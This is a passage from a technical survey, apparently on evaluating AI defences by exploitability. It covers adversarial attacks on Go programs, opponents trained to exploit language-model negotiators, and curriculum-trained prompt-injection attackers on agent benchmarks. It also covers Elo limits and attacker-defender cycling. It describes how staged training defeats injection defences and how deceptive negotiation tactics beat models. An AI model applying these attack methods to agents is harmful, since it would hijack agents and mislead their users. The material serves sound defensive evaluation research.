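D1 and D2 tie on the plain average, but D1 is 10 points more exploitable. The gap between average and worst results can be much larger. Timbers and colleagues trained a player for Leduc poker, a card game small enough to solve exactly, and matched it against a near-perfect opponent. The opponent won 0.72 units per game, about 30% of what a best response would have won. A near-perfect player protects itself but doesn't try to exploit its opponent's mistakes. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, someone who picks at random only breaks even against someone who always plays rock.

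Regret holds the opponent's strategy fixed, whereas exploitability lets the opponent change it. A defender who uses D2 against A2 has no regret, since switching to D1 would raise the attack success rate from 20% to 80%. The same defender has an exploitability of 25 points because the attacker can switch to A1. Leaving strategies out of the table can hide exploitability. A tester who knows only A2 would conclude that D2 achieves the best possible guarantee, 20%, and has zero exploitability.

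An attack success rate describes one attack or one attacker, and doesn't measure how much better the defence could have been. An 80% success rate for the best attack is a bad result if another defence could have held every attack to 45% or less, but a good one if no defence could have guaranteed a rate below 78%.

Nobody knows $V$, the best achievable guarantee, for deployed agents that have to be useful. Without that requirement, $V$ is zero, because an agent that does nothing is immune to every attack. Since $V$ is otherwise unknown, testers usually report the highest attack success rate they can find. This is enough to compare two defences that face the same attackers and have to do the same work, because $V$ is the same for both.

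Exploitability can also be too coarse. A strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play is as exploitable as a program that always resigns, since a best response beats either of them every time. Timbers and colleagues suggest measuring how much training an attacker needs before it starts to win, which would distinguish the two programs.

### Training an approximate best response

Computing an exact best response means working through every situation that could arise in the game. This takes 30 microseconds for Leduc poker. It is barely feasible for heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player poker game with about $10^{14}$ decision points. It is infeasible for the no-limit version, which has around $10^{160}$, and for Go, which has around $10^{170}$. It is also infeasible for agents that read text, because a planted message of 100 tokens (pieces of words), each from a vocabulary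 of 100,000, can take $10^{500}$ forms.

Timbers and colleagues instead train an attacker against the policy they want to test:

1. They freeze the target. A target that never changes is just part of the environment, so the attacker faces an ordinary learning problem with nobody else adapting.
2. Before each move, the attacker simulates many continuations of the game, using the target's own policy to predict its replies. In card games, each simulation starts by drawing a hand for the target, with probabilities based on how the target has played so far.
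3. When a simulation stops before the game ends, a neural network estimates the result.
4. The attacker chooses a move according to how often the simulations tried each one.
5. After the game, the researchers train the network to predict both the search's choices and the final result, which makes the next search better.
6. After many games, they measure the attacker's average payoff.

The attacker has to draw a hand in step 2 because it isn't allowed to see the target's real cards. If it saw them, it could win more than any legal best response, and the test would overstate the target's exploitability.

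In two small games where the exact exploitability is known, the neural-network version found between 86% and 97% of it. In a simplified form of no-limit hold'em, Timbers and colleagues compared their trained attacker with local best response, an older method that relies on a hand-written poker rule. Against a player who acts at random, the trained attacker found 99% of the exploitability, compared with 65% for local best response. Against a player who always calls, it found 69%, compared with 99% for local best response. A tester who used only one method would have underestimated the exploitability of one of these players by about a third.

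Training an attacker also takes a lot of computation. The chess and Go experiments used 68 of Google's AI chips for a day. The thesis *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a faster method that doesn't train an attacker. It searches for situations in which an agent does badly, but like a trained attacker, it can miss weaknesses.

### Superhuman Go programs

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a program that beats every human at an adversarial game is also hard to exploit. It used a training method similar to the one above to attack KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't read its weights, and it trained against successively stronger versions of KataGo.

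The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. Training the attacker took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. This arguably exploits the scoring rules more than the program's play. Timbers and colleagues had found a similar weakness in their own Go program, and noted that human players would have counted those games as wins for the program.

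The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing while passing could still affect the result. The attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched program, so a static retest would have suggested that the patch worked. But when they trained an attacker against the patched program, it found a different weakness. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

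This attacker, which loses to amateurs, won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits per move. Visits measure how much the program searches before moving, and at that setting KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. If the players alternate colours, perfect play guarantees at least half the points, so KataGo's exploitability is at least 47 percentage points out of a possible 50. With 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

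The attacker needed a copy of KataGo to practise on, but people can exploit the weakness without one. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack by studying the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. The original attacker then won none of 50 games against a newer version searching only 32 visits per move. After further training against the newer networks, the attacker won 47% of 400 games with KataGo searching 4,096 visits per move.

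Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's own training on ring positions, which had continued in the meantime. The second was a training loop of nine rounds, in each of which the defender learned to beat the latest attacker and a new attacker then trained against the defender. For the third, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the old type was to blame. They trained new attackers against each:

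| Defence | Attacker | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 | New attack without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 | New ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine training rounds | Attacker from outside the loop | 512 | 81% |
| Nine training rounds | Attacker from outside the loop | 4,096 | 4% |
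| Nine training rounds | Last attacker in the loop | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | New ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

None of the defences withstood new attackers. Most of the reliable attacks were variants of the ring attack, which novices can easily learn to avoid. The defences did make attacks harder. According to *Beyond the Board*, an account of the work by the research organisation FAR.AI, the new ring attack on the December 2023 version won 65% of games at 4,096 visits but only 27% at 65,536. The attackers still took fairly little compute to train compared with the programs they beat. The one that won 81% of games used less than 5% of the defender's training compute.

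With the nine-round defender at 4,096 visits, the attacker from outside the loop stopped improving at a 4% win rate, so a tester using only that attacker might have concluded that the defence was nearly secure at this level of search. But the last attacker in the loop won 42% of games against the same defender, even when the defender searched 16 times as much.

High average strength doesn't guarantee low exploitability. Wang, Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. But Go also makes defence easier in some ways, because the attacker can only place stones or pass, and the program trained for an adversarial game from the start.

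### Language models in four economic games

In *Profit is the Red Team*, Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026) trained opponents against language-model agents in four games: bargaining over a fixed sum, bidding in an auction, agreeing on a price, and sharing the cost of a public project. Each opponent was also a language model, and a search program wrote variants of the opponent's instructions, played each variant against a fixed target, kept those that earned the most on average, and repeated the process. The only feedback was the opponent's profit, so nobody had to define in advance what counted as an attack.

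In the bargaining game, the players divide 100 points and each pays a cost of 30 if they reach a deal, which leaves 40 points of profit to share. Either player can walk away with zero. Before optimization, the opponent earned between 20 and 22 points on average, roughly an even split. These are the averages over 20 games after optimization:

| Target model | Opponent's profit | Target's profit |
|---|---|---|
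| GPT-OSS-120B | 65.0 | −25.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 64.5 | −24.5 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 57.9 | −17.9 |
| GLM-4.6 | 55.3 | −15.3 |
| Kimi-K2 | 42.4 | −2.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 39.1 | −13.1 |

All six models lost points on average in a game where they could have guaranteed zero by refusing every deal. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, did 25 points worse than that. Comparing a model's result with what it could have guaranteed is valid even though bargaining isn't zero-sum and both sides gain from a fair deal. The opponent was maximizing its own profit, not the target's loss, so an opponent trying to cause losses might have caused larger ones.

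The opponent's profit alone makes GPT-5.2 look better than it was. Every deal creates 40 points of total profit, but the two averages in GPT-5.2's row add up to only 26, so the players must have reached a deal in 13 of the 20 games. GPT-5.2 lost an average of about 20 points per deal.

The successful opponents mostly used ordinary negotiating pressure, such as false urgency and invented constraints, and sometimes misstated the rules. A filter that looks for typical prompt injections could easily miss these tactics.

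The researchers also had each target model summarize its worst games as a short list of rules, which they added to its instructions. In the bargaining game, every target then averaged a profit of 1.6 to 9.3 points against the same opponent. This is a static test of the new policy, because the opponent had trained against the old one. According to the paper, the improved targets mostly held up against newly optimized opponents in preliminary tests, but a minority of cases needed more rounds of training.

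### What a failed search can show

The best attack that a tester has tried gives only a minimum for the exploitability, because a better one may exist:

$$\max_{a \,\in\, \text{tried}} r(\sigma_D, a) \;\le\; \max_{a} r(\sigma_D, a).$$

A better attack raises this minimum and a failed one doesn't change it, which is why *AutoDojo* treats a single success as enough to show that a realistic attacker can beat a system. A single success doesn't give a reliable success rate, though, and even a measured rate can be too high. If a tester tries 1,000 attacks a few times each and reports the best score, some of that score will be luck. The tester should rerun the winning attack on fresh cases, as Wang, Politi and colleagues did with their optimized opponents.

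An attacker can fail for reasons unrelated to the target's strength. Timbers and colleagues trained an attacker against their chess program, and the attacker learned to beat an early version but not later ones. Those were still beatable, since the finished program couldn't beat the chess engine Stockfish above level 5. The researchers think the attacker never won a game against the later versions and so had nothing to learn from.

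Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, a study from September 2026, found the same problem with prompt injection. They train an attacking model by having it write a group of $K$ messages for each test case and comparing which ones work. If all of them fail, or all succeed, there is nothing to compare and the model learns nothing. If each message succeeds with probability $s$, the chance that a group is informative is

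$$1 - (1-s)^K - s^K.$$

With ten messages per group and a success probability of one in 100,000, only about one group in 10,000 teaches the attacker anything.

The targets were GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra, two OpenAI models, on AgentDyn, a benchmark with 560 injection cases. An attacker trained directly against either model never succeeded, even with ten attempts per case. The researchers then trained the same small model with the same method and data, but against easier targets first. These are the success rates within ten attempts:

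| Targets during training | Against GPT-5.6-Luna | Against GPT-5.6-Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Only the model under test | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, then Luna | 1.4% | not reported |
| GPT-5-nano, then the model under test | 87.5% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5-nano, then Luna, then Terra | 93.8% | 45.0% |

The 0% result came from 5,600 failed attempts against each model. If the attempts were independent, a tester could be 95% confident that this attacker's success rate was below about 0.05%. That bound would be correct, but the tester would learn almost nothing from it about either model's exploitability, because another attacker succeeded in 45% of cases against Terra and 94% against Luna. The staged attackers trained for longer in total, but extra training wouldn't have helped an attacker that never got a reward.

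The final attacker also worked on models it had never trained against. It succeeded within ten attempts in 47.3% of cases against GPT-6-Luna, while the benchmark's standard attack, given one attempt, succeeded in 0%. The standard attack also scored 0% against four other new models, so it would have ranked all five equally. The final attacker's success rates against them ranged from 21.8% to 95.4% within ten attempts.

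Better training methods can help against harder targets, but they don't help when the attacker never succeeds. In the zero-reward runs, the researchers were already using PISmith, a method designed for targets that are hard to attack. *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) introduced the method after standard training stalled near zero against a version of MetaSecAlign. It gives more weight to rare successes and keeps the attacker trying varied messages, and it beat that defence.

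Reporting how often the attacker succeeded against the actual target during training is more informative than showing that the attack method works on a weaker model. The attacker trained on GPT-4o-mini did well against that model but still failed against Luna. If an attacker never succeeded against the target during training, its final 0% success rate shows only that it had no successes to learn from.

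A failed or weak attack is better evidence of robustness if the attacker clearly improved before levelling off. Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reasoning*, trained a program called Solly to play a small version of Liar's Poker, a bluffing game. Solly won 48% of 100 two-player hands against elite human players, too few to distinguish it from an equal player. It won 44% of 1,000 hands against an attacker trained specifically to beat it, a small but clear loss. An attacker with a larger network did no better. Solly may therefore be much less exploitable than KataGo, but the researchers call their estimate of its exploitability a lower bound, because a better attacker could win more.

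### Proofs that cover every attacker

Only a proof can give an upper limit on what any attacker can achieve. *Shielded Analysis* (Hsain and Almuhammadi, 2026) proves such a limit for a computer network of five machines. The attacker starts on one machine, can spread to others, and can take a machine offline at most twice. The defender can monitor, isolate and repair machines. It must keep at least three machines in operation and prevent the database and the backup server from both being compromised or offline at the same time.

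The method works backwards, starting with the set of states in which the defender has already failed. It then adds each state where it is the attacker's turn and at least one move leads into the set, and each state where it is the defender's turn and every move leads into the set. It repeats this until no more states can be added. In the remaining states, the defender always has a move on its turn that stays outside the set, and no move by the attacker leads into it.

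The model has 150,000 states, of which 100,000 count as failures from the beginning. Four rounds add another 26,270 failures and leave 23,730 safe states, including the starting state. A defender who only makes moves that stay within the safe states can therefore avoid failure forever against every permitted attacker. If the starting state had been in the failure set, that would have proved that no defence exists, which failed training runs can't prove. A proof against a broad set of attackers also covers any narrower set, because taking moves away from the attacker can't shrink the safe region.

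However, the proof applies to a model in which both sides take turns and see the whole state, each action has only one possible outcome, and the attacker can make only the listed moves. It also covers only a defender that stays within the safe moves, so a learned policy without that restriction could still fail. The number of states also grows quickly with the number of machines, and 20 machines under the same rules would have more than $10^{15}$ states.

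Nobody has a comparable model of a language-model agent, which can receive any text and may react unpredictably. The closest approach is to limit what the agent can do, whatever it reads. *AutoDojo* reports that the most robust defences it tested were CaMeL and ROPE, which restrict where the inputs to the agent's tools may come from instead of trying to recognize malicious text. A proof about such a restriction would cover only the actions it controls, so it wouldn't rule out, for example, a misleading summary that the agent writes without using a tool.

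Even a valid proof guarantees only the property it proves. Hsain and Almuhammadi proved that the defender can hold out in five versions of their network. In two of these, the numbers of safe states differed by only 548 out of 150,000. They then trained an attacker and a defender against each other, with both restricted to the safe states. In one of the two versions, an average of 80.7% of the machines were free of the attacker and operating normally, compared with only 22.7% in the other. These percentages come from training, not from the proof, so a better attacker might lower them.

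## Intransitive strategies: when no single order of strength exists

The attacker that beats KataGo loses to amateurs, but KataGo beats professionals and so would beat those amateurs too. Because of this cycle, any ranking of the three from strongest to weakest gets at least one pairing wrong. A tester can still estimate KataGo's exploitability, which depends only on the opponent that does best against it. But leaderboards and averages put every system on a single scale, which works only if the results contain no such cycles.

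### Cycles and orders

Let $p_{ij}$ be the probability that agent $i$ wins against agent $j$, counting a draw as half a win. Agent $i$ beats agent $j$ if $p_{ij} > 0.5$. Results are transitive if $i$ beats $k$ whenever $i$ beats $j$ and $j$ beats $k$. A cycle is a list of agents in which each beats the next and the last beats the first. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of Elo*, call a game fully cyclic if a single cycle runs through all the players, as in rock-paper-scissors. They argue that real games lie between fully cyclic and fully transitive.

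Transitive results guarantee only that players can be ranked in order. Most rating systems assume more, because they also use the distance between two ratings to predict how often one player will beat the other.

### The Elo rating

Arpad Elo devised the best-known rating system for chess. Each player has a rating $r_i$, and the predicted chance that $i$ beats $j$ depends only on the difference between their ratings:

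$$\hat{p}_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(r_i - r_j)/400}}.$$

Equal ratings give a 50% chance, and a lead of 400 points gives odds of 10 to 1, or 91%. After each game, the winner takes points from the loser. With $S_{ij} = 1$ if $i$ wins and 0 if $i$ loses, the update is

$$r_i \leftarrow r_i + \eta\,(S_{ij} - \hat{p}_{ij}),$$

where $\eta$ is usually 16 or 32. At 32, beating an equal earns 16 points, and beating somebody rated 400 points higher earns 29.

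Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) show in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* that if all pairs play equally often, Elo ratings settle where each player's predicted number of wins matches the actual number. In rock-paper-scissors, each option wins as often as it loses, so all three get equal ratings. Elo then predicts a 50% chance of winning every match. This is correct as an average for each option but useless for predicting any particular match, since paper always beats rock.

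The condition for Elo to fit is easiest to see in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. Under Elo, the log-odds of $i$ beating $j$, written $A_{ij}$, are proportional to $r_i - r_j$. Going round any three players, the differences $r_i - r_j$, $r_j - r_k$ and $r_k - r_i$ add up to zero. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that Elo ratings can reproduce a table of results exactly if, and only if, the measured log-odds do the same for every triple:

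$$A_{ij} + A_{jk} + A_{ki} = 0.$$

Under the Elo model, if A beats B at odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, A must beat C at 6 to 1, or 86% of the time. If A beats C only 60% of the time, the results are still transitive, but no set of Elo ratings reproduces them.

Elo can get the order wrong even when a clear order exists. Bertrand and colleagues give a family of examples with three players. Suppose player 1 beats each of the others 55% of the time, and player 2 beats player 3 95% of the time. Player 1 should rank first because it is favored against both opponents. But if all pairs play equally often, Elo ranks player 2 first, because its frequent wins against player 3 raise its average win rate to 70%, compared with 55% for player 1.

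*Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2024) proves that the ratings can also depend on who plays whom. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 75% of the time. If only A–B and B–C matches take place, A ends up about 191 points above B, and B the same distance above C. Elo then predicts that A beats C 90% of the time, when A actually loses 75% of those games. If only B–C and C–A matches take place, B comes first and A last. Playing more games doesn't help, because it only brings the ratings closer to the final values for that schedule. The paper shows that whenever the triple condition fails, at least two schedules lead to different final ratings. Ratings from a benchmark can therefore depend on how often it runs each attack.

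### Splitting the results into two parts

A result called the Hodge decomposition separates what a single scale can explain from what it can't. Put the log-odds $A_{ij}$ in a table $A$, in which $A_{ji} = -A_{ij}$. Give each of the $n$ agents a strength $r_i$ equal to the average of its row, counting zero for the match against itself. Then

$$A_{ij} = \underbrace{(r_i - r_j)}_{\text{transitive part}} + \underbrace{C_{ij}}_{\text{cyclic part}}, \qquad r_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} A_{ij}.$$

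The cyclic part $C$ is the part of the table that the strengths don't explain. Each of its rows sums to zero, so in total it helps an agent against some opponents as much as it hurts the agent against others. $C$ is zero when the triple condition holds. The same split works for any table in which swapping the two players flips the sign, such as win rates with 50% subtracted.

Balduzzi and colleagues apply these ideas to results from DeepMind's development of AlphaGo, the first program to beat a top professional at Go. One version of AlphaGo used a value network, which estimates who is winning, and another used a policy network, which suggests moves. The value-network version beat the policy-network version in 70% of games, the policy-network version beat Zen, an unrelated Go program, in 100%, and Zen beat the value-network version in 60%.

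A win rate of 100% has infinite log-odds, so it is simpler to split the win rates themselves. After subtracting 50%, the value-network version has +20 points against the policy-network version and −10 against Zen, for an average of (0 + 20 − 10)/3 = 3.3. The policy-network version averages 10 and Zen −13.3. These are the two parts for each pairing, in percentage points:

| Pairing | Measured lead over 50% | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
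|---|---|---|---|
| Value network against policy network | +20 | −6.7 | +26.7 |
| Policy network against Zen | +50 | +23.3 | +26.7 |
| Zen against value network | +10 | −16.7 | +26.7 |

The cyclic part is larger than the transitive part in every row. In two of the three rows it also has the opposite sign, so a tester who went by average strength would pick the wrong winner.

Elo picks the wrong winner in the same two pairings. To repair this, Balduzzi and colleagues propose multidimensional Elo, which in its simplest version gives each agent a rating $r_i$ and two further numbers, $a_i$ and $b_i$. With ratings rescaled to absorb the constants in Elo's formula, the prediction is

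$$\hat{p}_{ij} = \sigma\left(r_i - r_j + a_i b_j - b_i a_j\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

The extra term changes sign when $i$ and $j$ swap places, as it must if one side's gain is the other's loss. If $(a_i, b_i)$ is a point on a plane, three agents spaced evenly round a circle each get a bonus against the next one, which is rock-paper-scissors. Further pairs of numbers can represent more complicated cycles. Balduzzi and colleagues fitted both systems to eight programs, Zen and seven versions of AlphaGo, and got these predictions for the three in the cycle:

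| Result | Measured | Elo | Multidimensional Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value network beats policy network | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy network beats Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen beats value network | 60% | 42% | 55% |

A model with three numbers per agent will usually fit a table of results better than a model with one, so a fairer test is to hide some results and predict them. Bertrand and colleagues did this with invented games, hiding a fifth of the cells. In a purely cyclic game, multidimensional Elo's mean squared error on the hidden cells was 0.0046, against 0.079 for ordinary Elo. In a game built to satisfy Elo's assumptions, ordinary Elo was almost perfect and multidimensional Elo had an error of 0.0027. The extra numbers therefore improve predictions when cycles exist but slightly worsen them otherwise. Even when they help, they don't produce a single ranking, because the best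 choice among the three Go programs still depends on the opponent.

The cycle in the Go results is also easy to miss. Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues (2018), in *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, traced it to the introduction of a program unrelated to AlphaGo. A tester who compares only successive versions of one system, or attacks with only successive versions of one tool, may find a consistent ranking that would no longer hold if an unrelated system or tool were added.

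### Attackers and defenders never swap places

Defences face attackers, not each other, so the definition of a cycle, which requires one player to beat another, doesn't apply to them. The equivalent for defences is a reversal, where the first of two defences does better against one attacker and the second does better against a different attacker. If any pair of defences reverses, the order depends on who is attacking; otherwise, a single order is correct for every attacker.

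Balduzzi and colleagues extend the split to this kind of table by giving each agent an average skill and each task an average difficulty. For attack success rates, with defence $i$ in the rows and attack $j$ in the columns, it amounts to

$$r_{ij} = m + d_i + a_j + e_{ij}.$$

Here $m$ is the overall average, $d_i$ is how far the average of row $i$ is above $m$, $a_j$ is the same for column $j$, and $e_{ij}$ is the residual, the part the averages don't account for.

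In the running example, the overall average is 45%. Both defences average 45%, so $d_i$ is zero for each. A1 averages 40% and A2 averages 50%, so the averages predict 40% and 50% for both defences. These are the residuals:

| Residual, in points | A1 | A2 |
|---|---|---|
| D1 | 10 − 40 = −30 | 80 − 50 = +30 |
| D2 | 70 − 40 = +30 | 20 − 50 = −30 |

D1 does 60 points better than D2 against A1 and 60 points worse against A2. Their averages are equal, so the residuals account for all of both differences.

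A residual reverses the order of two defences only if it is large enough. With two defences and two attacks, all four residuals have the same size $e$, and both defences are the same distance $d$ from the overall average. One defence leads by $2(d + e)$ against one attack and by $2(d - e)$ against the other, so the order reverses exactly when $e$ is larger than $d$. In Anthropic's coding test, where Opus 5 did better against the older version of Shade and Fable 5.1 did better against the newer one, $d \approx 6.9$ points and $e \approx 10.2$ points. Converting the scores to log-odds would change these sizes but keep the reversal, because it doesn't change which defence did better against each attack.

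In the coding test, the better defence depends on the attack, but the newer Shade is the better attack on both systems. In a two-by-two table, two sides that keep adapting can cycle only if the better attack also depends on the defence, as it does in the running example. When only the order of the defences reverses, averages are misleading, but there is still a stable choice of which defence to ship.

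### The spinning top

In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) propose that in games people enjoy playing, cycles are most common among middling strategies and rare among the best and the worst. If height represents strength and width represents the amount of cycling, the game has the shape of a spinning top. They reason that a good game rewards practice, which requires a strong transitive part, but also allows many styles that counter each other. They argue that skill matters more and style less at the highest levels. The strategies at the bottom try to lose, and few of them lose to everything.

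They prove part of this. In a long game, two strategies can use their early moves to exchange numbers that identify them. They can then play towards the result that a prearranged table lists for that pair, and the table can be chosen so that the strategies form one enormous cycle. If each player can send $n$ bits before the result is settled, the game contains a cycle of about $2^n$ strategies. Go allows at least 1,000 bits. Such strategies are weak, because they are designed to lose to some opponents, and no person would play like that. The proof therefore shows that huge cycles exist, but not that the strongest strategies are free of them.

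Czarnecki and colleagues used experiments and a method called Nash clustering. The method finds the equilibrium mixture over all the strategies in a table and puts every strategy that the mixture uses into the first cluster. It then removes those strategies and repeats the process on the rest until none remain. Rock, paper and scissors form one cluster of three, while a fully transitive game has one strategy per cluster. Larger clusters mean more cycling. Earlier clusters are stronger in the sense that each, as a whole, at least breaks even against any later one, although a single member may still lose to a member of a later cluster.

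"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" examined nine games: Hex on a small board, Go and Quoridor on two small board sizes each, tic-tac-toe, a version of it in which completing a line loses, Connect Four, and the video game StarCraft II. Each of the eight board games had about 1,000 players, created by varying how far ahead a program searched and which random choices it made. Some of these players tried to lose. In all nine games, the clusters were largest among players of middling strength.

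The choice of players may explain some of this. Many of them moved at random only when their search couldn't reach the end of the game, so players that searched deeply had fewer ways to differ from one another. The StarCraft II data came from 900 agents that DeepMind trained for its AlphaStar program, many of them specifically to beat earlier ones. Czarnecki and colleagues caution that the shape may describe AlphaStar's training more than StarCraft itself.

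Several games used to study game theory, including rock-paper-scissors, didn't fit the pattern. In Blotto, players divide a fixed number of units among several fields, and whoever has more units in a field wins it. The clusters kept growing as players got stronger, because any predictable division has a counter and the best players must therefore mix more and more of them. Kuhn poker, a three-card game, gave similar results.

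### Human players

Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, looked for the same shape in over one billion records of human games. They grouped players by rating, treated each group as one strategy, and measured the size of the Nash clusters and the number of three-way cycles. Both peaked at ratings between 1300 and 1700. Sanjaya and colleagues suggest that this is why many players get stuck at that level, since improving there means learning to handle many different styles.

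Their method favours this result, though. When two groups had no games against each other, the researchers filled the gap with Elo's prediction, which can't contain a cycle. Most players are in the 1300–1700 range, so the gaps are probably concentrated at the extremes, where the method then finds few cycles. *JiangJun* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) reports the same shape in Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, but it filled gaps in the same way and used only about 10,000 games.

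Chance can also create apparent cycles. Li and colleagues report a cycle among three successive versions of a Xiangqi program, with win rates of 62%, 54% and 63%. They played at least 100 games per pairing. If they played about 100, the margin of error on the 54% is roughly 10 points either way, and the cycle may not exist. Bertrand and colleagues found that results among strong chess players on Lichess looked fully transitive when they included only pairs who had played each other more than 80 times. Results among StarCraft players looked less transitive, even with more than 200 games per pair. The chess result supports the hypothesis for the top of the game but does not test it for the middle, because the data covered only players rated above 2200.

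The top may also be narrow because strong players resemble each other. In most of the simulations in *The Almost Sure Evolution of Hierarchy Among Similar Competitors* (2024), results became more transitive as the competitors grew more alike. An attacker looking for a weakness has good reason to play differently from strong players, so this pattern may not hold for attackers.

Wang and colleagues present their KataGo results as evidence against the hypothesis, under which a program as strong as KataGo should have mostly transitive results. Nash clustering of KataGo, the attacker and an amateur would put all three in the same top cluster. A defender of the hypothesis could answer, perhaps rightly, that the attacker is highly unusual and that Czarnecki and colleagues were describing the strategies players normally use. But their board-game samples contained no player trained to beat one particular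 opponent. They do warn that learning algorithms can find weak strategies that beat a strong target, and that such cycles may be a bigger problem for programs than for people.

### Attacks on language-model agents

The hypothesis can't apply to these attacks as it stands, because it assumes a zero-sum game in which both players choose from the same strategies. It could be restated as the claim that reversals are common among middling defences and rare among the strongest.

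A defence like CaMeL fixes the agent's plan before the agent reads untrusted text. This one restriction blocks a wide range of attacks, so CaMeL should do better than a simple filter against nearly all of them. But security also resembles the game Blotto, because a developer has limited effort to divide among many possible weaknesses, and an attacker who can see the division will attack where the developer has put the least effort. If Blotto is the better comparison, reversals in the order of strength could become more common as both sides improve.

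Results so far are mixed on whether a single order of strength exists. When Nasr and colleagues attacked five prompt-injection defences on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the fixed template and the adaptive search ranked them in nearly the same order. Only Prompt Sandwiching and PromptGuard swapped places, and they were one point apart under search, which is well within chance for 80 cases. The two versions of Shade, however, ranked Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 in opposite orders. When Jain and colleagues re-sent attacks to other models, the original target also tended to rank last, but the comparison is somewhat unfair because they re-sent only messages that had already beaten that target once.

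A proper test would need a table with many defences of varying strength, all doing the same work, and many attackers from unrelated sources. Each cell would need enough attempts to tell a reversal from noise. At success rates around 20%, with about 500 independent cases per cell, a difference of 5 points is roughly twice its standard error. A reversal needs two such differences in opposite directions. The tester should also judge the strength of the defences on one half of the cases and count reversals on the other half, so that the same lucky results don't affect both.

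The strongest defences may show no reversals only because the attacks were too weak, like the standard attack on AgentDyn that scored 0% against five newer models. To check, the tester would have to train a new attacker against each of these defences, run every new attacker against all of them, and see whether the order holds. If each attacker does best against the defence it trained on, the strongest defences have no common order, even if earlier results suggested one.

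## Cycling: telling progress from repetition when both sides adapt

KataGo's developers patched the ring attack, and researchers then trained a new attacker that beat the patched version. A long series of such exchanges might make the program steadily harder to beat, or both sides might cycle, returning to earlier strategies instead of improving overall. A table of results can show intransitivity, but it can't show whether the players are improving or cycling as they adapt.

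Intransitivity and cycling can each occur without the other. The running example has an intransitive table, but if the developer ships D1 and never changes it, attackers move to A2 and stay there, so nothing cycles. The results between KataGo, its attacker and an amateur also form a loop, but nobody's training follows that loop.

Cycling without intransitivity usually comes from noise. Suppose that attacks of every kind succeed 20% of the time against one defence and 25% against another, so the first is always better. A developer who tests both each month on 50 fresh cases and ships whichever did better will pick the worse one about a quarter of the time, and so will keep switching between the two.

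### Four switches and back to the start

The loop in the running example occurs even without noise. When D1 faces A1, the attack success rate is 10%. Attackers switch to A2, which raises it to 80%, and the developer switches to D2, which lowers it to 20%. Attackers then return to A1, which raises it to 70%, and the developer returns to D1, which lowers it to 10% again. This process, in which each player in turn switches to the best response to the other's current strategy, is called best-response dynamics. Every switch improves the result for the side that makes it by at least 50 percentage points, but after four switches neither side has gained anything.

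Each side makes the mistake of treating the opponent's latest strategy as permanent. In fictitious play, which Wellman and colleagues trace to a 1951 paper by George Brown, each player instead assumes that the opponent will use each strategy as often as in the past, and picks the best response to that mixture.

In the running example, the developer then runs D1 whenever A1 has made up more than half of past attacks. Attackers use A1 whenever D1 has made up less than 5/12 of past defences. If they start with D1 and A1, and keep their current choice in a tie, they still go round the same loop, but more slowly each time. The first loop takes 15 rounds, the second 40 and the third 66.

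After 1,000 rounds, the developer has run D1 in 42.7% of rounds and attackers have used A1 in 47.8%. The equilibrium probabilities are 41.7% and 50%. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that these frequencies converge to an equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies.

However, the average converges but the current choice does not. In round 1,000 the developer is running D2, and an attacker who knows this can succeed 70% of the time. A developer who instead drew D1 or D2 at random and in secret, at the frequencies of the past 1,000 rounds, would limit attackers to a 45.6% success rate per attempt, almost the best possible guarantee. For a language model, this would mean keeping every earlier version and drawing one at random for each session. Developers normally ship the latest version, which doesn't have this guarantee.

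### Why smaller steps don't help

Real training changes a model gradually. Replicator dynamics, a model from evolutionary biology, is a simple way to check whether smaller steps bring the two sides together. It describes a population in which a strategy's share grows faster the more it outperforms the average. According to Wellman and colleagues, several standard reinforcement learning algorithms are formally related to it.

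Let $x$ be the share of defenders using D1 and $y$ the share of attackers using A1. With success rates written as fractions, the running example gives

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 1.2\,x(1-x)\left(y - \tfrac{1}{2}\right), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = -1.2\,y(1-y)\left(x - \tfrac{5}{12}\right).$$

D1 spreads while A1 is the more common attack, and A1 declines once D1's share exceeds 5/12. Differentiating shows that the following quantity never changes:

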